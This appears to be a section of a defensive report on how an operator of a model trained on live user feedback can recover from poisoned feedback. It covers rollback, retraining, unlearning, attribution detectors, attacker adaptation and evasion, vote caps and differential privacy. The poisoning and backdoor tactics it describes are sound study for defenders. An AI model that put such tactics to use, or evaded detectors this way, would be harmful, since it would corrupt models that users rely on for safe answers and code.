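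Rolling back means returning to a saved checkpoint from before the fault, and the computing part can be quick. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that Composer's weights take up about a terabyte, but only a small part changes between training steps. His company's software sends only the changes, usually in under a minute, and rebuilds an exact copy at the other end. The servers then pause for about 30 seconds to load it. Cassano said that Cursor uses the same technology to release models trained on live feedback. Returning to an older checkpoint means sending more changes or a full copy, but should still take only minutes or hours.

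OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day once it began. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced on 29 April that free users had the earlier version back and paying users would get it later that day. The three days before the rollback therefore mattered more than the rollback itself. An operator with a five-hour update cycle that wants to act sooner has to decide in advance who may order a rollback and on what evidence.

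The hard part of rolling back is choosing the checkpoint, because the latest one that passes a test may already contain poison. In the example where the rate of insecure code grows from 2% by a factor of 1.3 per update, the first three contaminated checkpoints have rates of 2.6%, 3.4% and 4.4%. With 400 test answers per checkpoint, only the third begins to stand out from chance variation, so an operator that went back one checkpoint from there would restore a contaminated model. The operator should test several earlier checkpoints with more samples and choose one from before the suspected accounts gave their first relevant feedback. Even this may not be enough if earlier poison is dormant. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, later preference data revived a backdoor that clean training had suppressed.

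A rollback also removes every good change made since the chosen checkpoint. A week of Composer updates could include fixes for other faults, including security faults. The operator should run its current tests on the older checkpoint, which may fail tests added since its release. If no checkpoint is safe, the operator can block the specific harmful output, for example by scanning generated code for disabled certificate checks, while it works on a repair.

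### Retraining without the flagged feedback

To bring the model up to date without the poison, the operator repeats the training from the clean checkpoint, leaving out the flagged interactions. The operator can do this faithfully only for the first contaminated update, because the clean checkpoint produced all the responses in that batch. Later batches contain responses from models that the poison had already changed.

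Hu and colleagues tested repairs of this kind within single rounds. They restored the weights from the start of a round, removed records with negative influence on the return target, and retrained on the rest. In four simulated environments, with three random seeds each, this mostly improved the model, while removing a similar number of random records mostly made it worse. In one round of the driving simulation, ordinary training had made the model worse. The influence scores for that round were unreliable, and removing the low-scoring records didn't help. An operator investigating a poisoned update might face the same problem, since ordinary training may have made the model worse in that round too.

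The operator can also use the comparison with random removal to decide what to do next. The comparison requires several training runs from the same clean checkpoint under each of three conditions: with all the data, without the flagged set, and without random sets of the same size and topic as the flagged set.

| Behaviour after retraining | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears only without the flagged set | The flagged feedback caused it | Train the replacement model without that feedback |
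| Disappears even with all the data | A random variation in the original run, or an error in the training software | Release nothing until the original fault can be reproduced or explained |
| Disappears with random removals but not with all the data | The behaviour depends on the amount of feedback, or the random sets contain the same poison | Compare with random sets that exclude linked accounts |
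| Persists in every run | The operator missed part of the poison, the checkpoint was not clean, or the cause is spread over much of the data | Test an older checkpoint and widen the search |

The size of the improvement shows whether the repair is complete. If removing the flagged set cuts insecure code from 20% of solutions to 12%, and random removals leave it between 19% and 21%, the flagged set accounts for about eight points. If the rate was 10% before the poison, about two points remain unexplained. The operator should keep looking for their source before resuming training on live feedback.

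### Unlearning as a shortcut

An operator could try to remove the flagged feedback's effect with approximate unlearning instead of retraining. This would suit a service that updates its model often, because the operator could repair the current checkpoint and keep the good changes made since the poisoned update.

Researchers first used unlearning to find poison. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts with an error that an attacker has caused in a classifier and looks for the training examples responsible. Its method groups the examples by their effect on the model's weights, uses unlearning to test the groups, and discards those that the attack didn't depend on. It then divides the remaining examples into new groups and repeats the process. In tests against six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, more than 98.4% of the examples it identified as poison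 were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of the poison. It also withstood four tactics designed to mislead it. These results are excellent, but the tests used fixed datasets and classifiers with a limited set of labels, advantages that a service training on its own model's responses doesn't have.

Removing the poison's effect has proved harder than locating the poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. Even when given the poisoned examples and a fairly large computing budget, the methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, including attacks on a single output and attacks that reduced overall performance. The researchers concluded that these methods offered little benefit over retraining.

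This doesn't contradict Shan and colleagues' results. An unlearning method can identify the responsible group if unlearning that group's data weakens the attack more than unlearning any other group's, whereas a repair has to remove the attack completely. But a guilty group will look innocent if the method fails to undo its effect.

Some methods designed for poison have done better. Schoepf's *Potion* is for the common case where the operator has found only part of the poison. It removed about 94% of the poison's effect, compared with about 41% for retraining without the examples that had been found. In the later *Redirection for Erasing Memory*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) redirect the effect of corrupted examples into newly added parts of the network, then switch those parts off. They report that their method performed well across differences in how much of the corrupted data was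 known and how regular it was, while earlier methods failed predictably outside the conditions they were designed for. Both sets of results come from image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a language model that has become slightly more likely to write insecure code.

An operator could still use unlearning as a temporary measure if the repaired checkpoint passes the same tests of the target behaviour as a retrained one. The tests should include paraphrases and related subjects, since the model may have stopped giving one bad answer but still have the tendency that produced it. Retraining from a clean checkpoint remains the safer permanent repair when the operator has found most of the poison.

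### Feedback on a contaminated model's responses

After a day's investigation, the operator has four or five batches of feedback on responses from contaminated checkpoints. Most of this feedback comes from honest people and has nothing to do with the poisoned subject. The simplest choice is to discard all of it. The operator loses a day of learning but can start collecting fresh feedback on the restored checkpoint at once, so a service with a short update cycle loses relatively little. A provider that spends months collecting data for each update has more reason to save what it can.

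Removing only the responses that show the bad behaviour may leave its causes in place. In Blank and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy, the model became more likely to give in to users after training on preference pairs that contained almost no disagreements between user and model. A contaminated coding model might similarly pass on a general carelessness through solutions that contain no obvious security fault. Before reusing the data, the operator can train a small model on a sample of it, train another on a sample of the same size from before the contamination, and compare the two for the target behaviour.

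Users' prompts are easier to reuse than the model's responses. The operator can give the first prompt of each session to the clean checkpoint and score the new response with an automatic test, such as whether the code runs and passes a security scan. The operator can't reuse the user's original acceptance, because it applied to a different response. Later prompts in a session are less useful, since users wrote them in reply to the contaminated model.

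The operator also has to find out where else the data was used. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of its data, including records of developers working with AI agents. If a company reuses interactions like this, rolling back the original model does not fix a larger model that has already learned from the same records. The operator therefore needs to record which models and datasets used each batch, so that it can exclude the flagged interactions from all of them and test the other models for the same behaviour.

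None of these measures changes what users have already done with the model's responses. Insecure code that a programmer accepted before a rollback is still in the program afterward, and may be running on a public server. The operator can use the logs that help investigators find the poisoners to identify who received the insecure code, and can warn those users without waiting to learn whether anyone planted the fault.

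## How attackers can adapt and what limits them

After an operator removes a group's votes, the same people may soon return, and they may have worked out how they were caught. Most of the experiments described so far did not try to hide the poison from an attribution method. Their detection rates therefore probably overstate how often an operator would catch an adaptive attacker, who knows or guesses how the detector works and changes tactics to avoid it.

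Filters that discard unusual training examples also once looked better than they were, because many published attacks were designed without considering defences. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that common filters stopped many of those attacks but failed against attacks designed to evade them. With 3% poisoned data, the evasive attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. An operator should therefore test an attribution detector against people who know how it works and can change their approach after seeing its results.

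### What an attribution detector assumes

Attribution depends on several assumptions, and an attacker may need to make only one of them false.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows the target behaviour | Nobody computes the scores that would reveal the poison | Save what is needed to score old feedback later, and search a changing list of targets |
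| The trusted set is clean | Harmful feedback can look helpful | Limit who can add to the set, and compare results from two sets built separately |
| Single scores reveal the effect | Each poisoned vote looks ordinary | Score linked accounts together |
| The stored records go back to the cause | Investigators find only the people who later reinforced the behaviour | Keep records for longer than users usually take to notice a fault |
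| Accounts are expensive | One person can look like a crowd | Make it costly for an account's votes to count in training |

A list of targets works best if attackers can't read it, but then an accused user can't tell whether the operator chose the target afterwards to fit the accusation. The operator could give an outside auditor a dated copy of the list before each search, and the auditor could confirm on appeal that the target was on it.

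Group scoring matters even for tiny groups. Rose and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, removing one contributor at a time fails completely if two contributors hold the same poison.

Some ways of hiding poison also weaken it. Shan and colleagues found that attacks disguised as clean data stopped working before their tracing method for classifiers did. In one test, the few poisoned examples that the method missed had contributed almost nothing to the attack. But spreading votes over more accounts or more time doesn't necessarily weaken any single vote, so the operator has to make those tactics harder in some other way.

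### What limits cost the attacker and honest users

Suppose that about 100 poisoned votes are enough to change an answer, as in the smallest successful experiments, and that the operator counts at most five votes from each account. The attacker then needs

100 votes ÷ 5 votes per account = 20 accounts

If the attacker spreads the votes over 30 five-hour cycles (just over six days), each cycle contains only three or four of them, and each account votes about once every six cycles.

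This calculation assumes that the operator keeps a permanent count of the votes it has accepted from each account. If the count resets every cycle, one account can supply all 100 votes in 20 cycles. If it resets every day, four accounts are enough for the six-day attack. If it resets every month, two accounts can supply the votes in ten months, although later training on honest feedback may undo some of the early votes' effect by then. If the count never resets, the attacker needs 20 accounts however long the attack takes.

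Longer memory also helps investigators notice a slow attack. Suppose honest users normally cast about ten votes per cycle for the false answer, give or take three (√10). Three or four extra votes in one cycle would not stand out. Over 30 cycles, however, the operator would expect 300 votes, give or take 17, and would see about 400, a difference almost six times the typical variation. The operator should measure the normal rate from votes cast before the suspected attack, because successful poison also raises the number of honest votes for the false answer.

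Keeping records for longer reduces users' privacy. The operator can enforce a cap with only a running count for each coded account, but to find out which accounts supplied the extra 100 votes, it also has to keep the subject and time of every vote, including votes from people who asked about their own illnesses.

The price of an attack rises in proportion to the price of an account. If an account costs 50 cents, 20 accounts cost $10. If the operator counts votes only from subscribers who pay $20 a month, the same 20 accounts cost $400. That would probably deter a prankster but not a supplement company. It would also exclude honest people who can't or won't pay, so the remaining feedback would represent users less well. A waiting period before an account's votes count would similarly exclude newcomers until it ends. Attackers can get around both measures by using stolen accounts whose owners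 have already paid and waited.

Lowering the cap from five votes to one would raise the number of accounts an attacker needs from 20 to 100, but it would also discard many votes from honest people who give a lot of feedback. Suppose 9,000 users cast two votes each and 1,000 cast 50 each.

| Cap per account | Votes counted | Share of heavy users' votes counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68,000 | 100% |
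| Five | 23,000 | 10% |
| One | 10,000 | 2% |

A cap can even help the attacker. If four pharmacists have each corrected the answer about blood-pressure tablets 30 times, their 120 corrections outnumber the 100 poisoned votes. With a cap of five per account, only 20 of the corrections count, but all 100 poisoned votes still count because the attacker cast five from each of 20 accounts.

The operator could apply the cap to each subject separately, so that a pharmacist could cast five votes on each of 40 medicines. But the same 20 malicious accounts could then attack all 40. Exempting verified experts from the cap would preserve more of their corrections but make their accounts more valuable to steal.

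### Manipulated scores and innocent suspects

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that whoever trains a simple image classifier can move chosen examples to the top of the influence ranking. This worked for up to 88% of the examples tried and changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points. Ordinary users can't do this because they don't control training, but an operator or its contractor could, which matters when either presents scores as evidence against a user. According to the paper, nobody can detect such manipulation without access to the training process or its logs. An auditor who handles a disputed case therefore needs the saved checkpoints and should repeat some of the training steps, not just the final calculation. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some examples have scores that no choice of model can manipulate, so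 an operator can't necessarily incriminate any user it chooses.

People who only supply data can manipulate scores too. In tests on small image and text models in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), contributors increased their share of the most influential examples to between 1.85 and 6.43 times its original value. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi found in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) that outsiders could manipulate scores that measure how strongly an image classifier memorises an example.

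The contributors in Wang and colleagues' experiments wanted high scores because the scores determined their pay. A poisoner who fears detection would usually want a low score, and neither study tested that case. But if an operator uses influence scores both to reward helpful users and to find harmful ones, an attacker could inflate their score to gain trust and then use that trust to poison the model. The operator should base trust on evidence that doesn't depend on the scores, such as reviewers' checks of a sample of the user's feedback.

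None of this work shows an attacker framing an innocent user for a harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues prove that when an attacker changes k of n training examples, the influence-function scores of the unchanged examples shift only by an amount proportional to k/n, which suggests limits on framing someone through the scores alone. If an attacker changes 100 votes in a million, k/n is one in 10,000.

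The proof assumes that scores stay within fixed limits however large the dataset is, which may not be true for a subject that few people vote on. In the sixty-vote example, each of the eight honest votes for the false answer scored 0.021, but would have scored 0.125 without the coordinated accounts. Other people's votes can therefore change a score sixfold, although here the change made the honest users look less responsible. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied distributed training, where participants train on their own data and share the updates. It found that one participant could raise its own measured contribution and change honest participants' shares without reducing accuracy.

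*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) proposes a partial defence that replaces each score with an interval guaranteed to cover every value the score could take if the training data changed by a limited amount. An operator could decline to rank one account above another when their intervals overlap. However, the intervals would have to allow for a change as large as the suspected attack, and on an obscure subject that might make them too wide to distinguish between accounts.

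An attacker could also frame someone without tampering with the scores. Rose and colleagues assume that people report errors honestly, but note that a malicious reporter could submit events chosen to incriminate a particular contributor. An operator should therefore reproduce a reported fault in its own tests before trying to trace who caused it. Bursztein also warns that attackers have boosted innocent people's content to get those people penalised.

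Leave-out retraining can clear a user whose high score is false, because removing that user's feedback won't change the behaviour, but it can't clear people whose votes did contribute. If someone misleads fifty users into sincerely upvoting a false claim, every causal test will identify those votes as a cause, and only a review of how the users came to believe the claim can show that they are victims too.

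### Limiting harm without identifying anyone

The best argument against relying on attribution is that an operator may not have to identify poisoners. If it limits each account's influence so that no small group can change the model much, it doesn't need a target, a trusted set or old records, and it doesn't accuse anyone. This protection still depends on how much accounts cost, because one person can open several.

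Unlike a cap on votes, clipping limits how far each counted vote changes the model. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, so clipping often weakens them more.

Coordinated votes can have the opposite property. In the sixty-vote example, the 48 votes for the false answer had gradients of length 0.2, while the 12 votes for the truth had gradients of length 0.8. If the operator clips gradients at 0.5, only the votes for the truth get weaker. Training settles where the two sides balance, so if p is the probability of the true answer,

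12 × 0.5 = 48 × p, which gives p = 0.125

Without clipping, p was 0.20, so the defence has made the attack stronger.

Training normally averages users' contributions, so one extreme contribution can move the result a long way. Robust aggregation limits this effect by using, for example, the median instead. For nine contributions of 0.1 and one of 10, the average is 1.09 and the median is 0.1.

On a narrow subject, a median can also erase honest corrections. Suppose 10,000 users contribute to an update and only 60 of them vote on the supplement. For the weights that mainly affect that subject, nearly every contribution is close to zero, so the median is too. The model learns nothing about the supplement from either the attackers or the pharmacist. If the operator takes the median among only the 60 who voted on it, the false answer wins by 48 votes to 12. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients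 in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that defences applied during distributed training often had limited effect when there were many malicious participants or when participants' data differed greatly. They therefore proposed tracing the attackers afterwards.

*RoDiF* (2026) has a related weakness. It trains diffusion policies, which are often used to control robots, on preferences that may contain errors. If a policy had to agree with every label, one wrong label could permanently rule out the policy that people want. *RoDiF* therefore requires agreement with only a share of the labels, which means the operator has to assume an upper limit on the share that are corrupted. If that limit were 1% of 10,000 labels, a policy could disagree with 100 of them. In the sixty-vote example, a model that gave the true answer would disagree with 48 labels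 and a model that gave the false answer would disagree with 12, so this requirement alone would accept both.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows why an operator may not notice that its labels are bad enough to need such a method. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random 10% of pairs lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more informative, since it shrank steadily as more pairs were swapped. The swaps were random, so the result doesn't show whether the gap would reveal a hundred coordinated votes on one subject.

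### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee against even an attacker who knows the defence. Researchers designed it to stop a trained model from revealing whether it had learned from a particular person's data. To do this, it limits how much that data can change the model, which also limits poisoning. In the user-level version, the guarantee covers everything one account contributes:

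P(outcome with the account's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

An operator can add random noise during training to limit how much a group of accounts can change the probability of any outcome. An outcome can be anything about the trained model, such as recommending a particular supplement in more than half of its answers. For k accounts acting together, the probability can change by at most a factor of e^(kε), where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the limit for twenty colluding users is e², or about 7.4, so an outcome with a 1% chance without them has at most a 7.4% chance with them.

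The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows, because each additional account multiplies the limit by e^0.1, or about 1.1. With 46 accounts, the same outcome could have a probability of about 99%, so the guarantee would offer almost no protection.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved the corresponding limit for individual training examples. An operator that protected only single votes at ε = 0.1 would have to count all 100 votes from the twenty accounts, and the factor would be e^10, or about 22,000. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on small models, attacks became more effective as the number of poisoned examples grew but never reached the theoretical limit, so either the real protection is stronger than the proof guarantees or more effective attacks exist.

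Repeated updates also weaken the guarantee. If each account votes in five cycles and each update uses ε = 0.1, then under the simplest accounting these add up to ε = 0.5 per account, and the limit for twenty accounts is again e^10. To keep the total at 0.1, the operator would have to use ε = 0.02 in each update, which requires about five times as much noise. But the limit also covers the poison's effect on honest users' later feedback, an effect that attribution struggles to trace, as long as the poison reaches those users only through the released models.

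The main drawback is that the noise reduces accuracy. It has to be large enough to hide one user's contribution, and it affects rare subjects most. In the simplest case, an operator publishing a count of votes at ε = 0.1, with one vote per user, has to add noise that typically changes the count by about ten. That hardly matters for a count of 60,000 votes, but it can reverse a close result among 60. Training a language model is harder because the operator has to add noise to every weight it trains.

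Experiments on classifiers suggest that differential privacy can severely reduce accuracy. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), using it to bring an attack's success rate below 15% on a standard set of small photographs lowered validation accuracy by more than 20%. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier work in which differential privacy gave some protection against particular attacks but disappointing results against backdoors. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of distributed training, calls differential privacy both a strong and a weak defence, because it works whatever the attacker's goal is, but only if the attacker's contribution is limited and the operator accepts the noise. These results don't show how much user-level privacy would degrade a chat model trained on votes.

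The limit also applies to honest users. At ε = 0.1, five pharmacists who correct a dangerous answer can raise the chance that the model is corrected from 1% to at most 1.6%. The operator can get around this by having an expert check the correction and then adding it to a separate set of training examples written by staff. That set doesn't need noise because users can't contribute to it directly.
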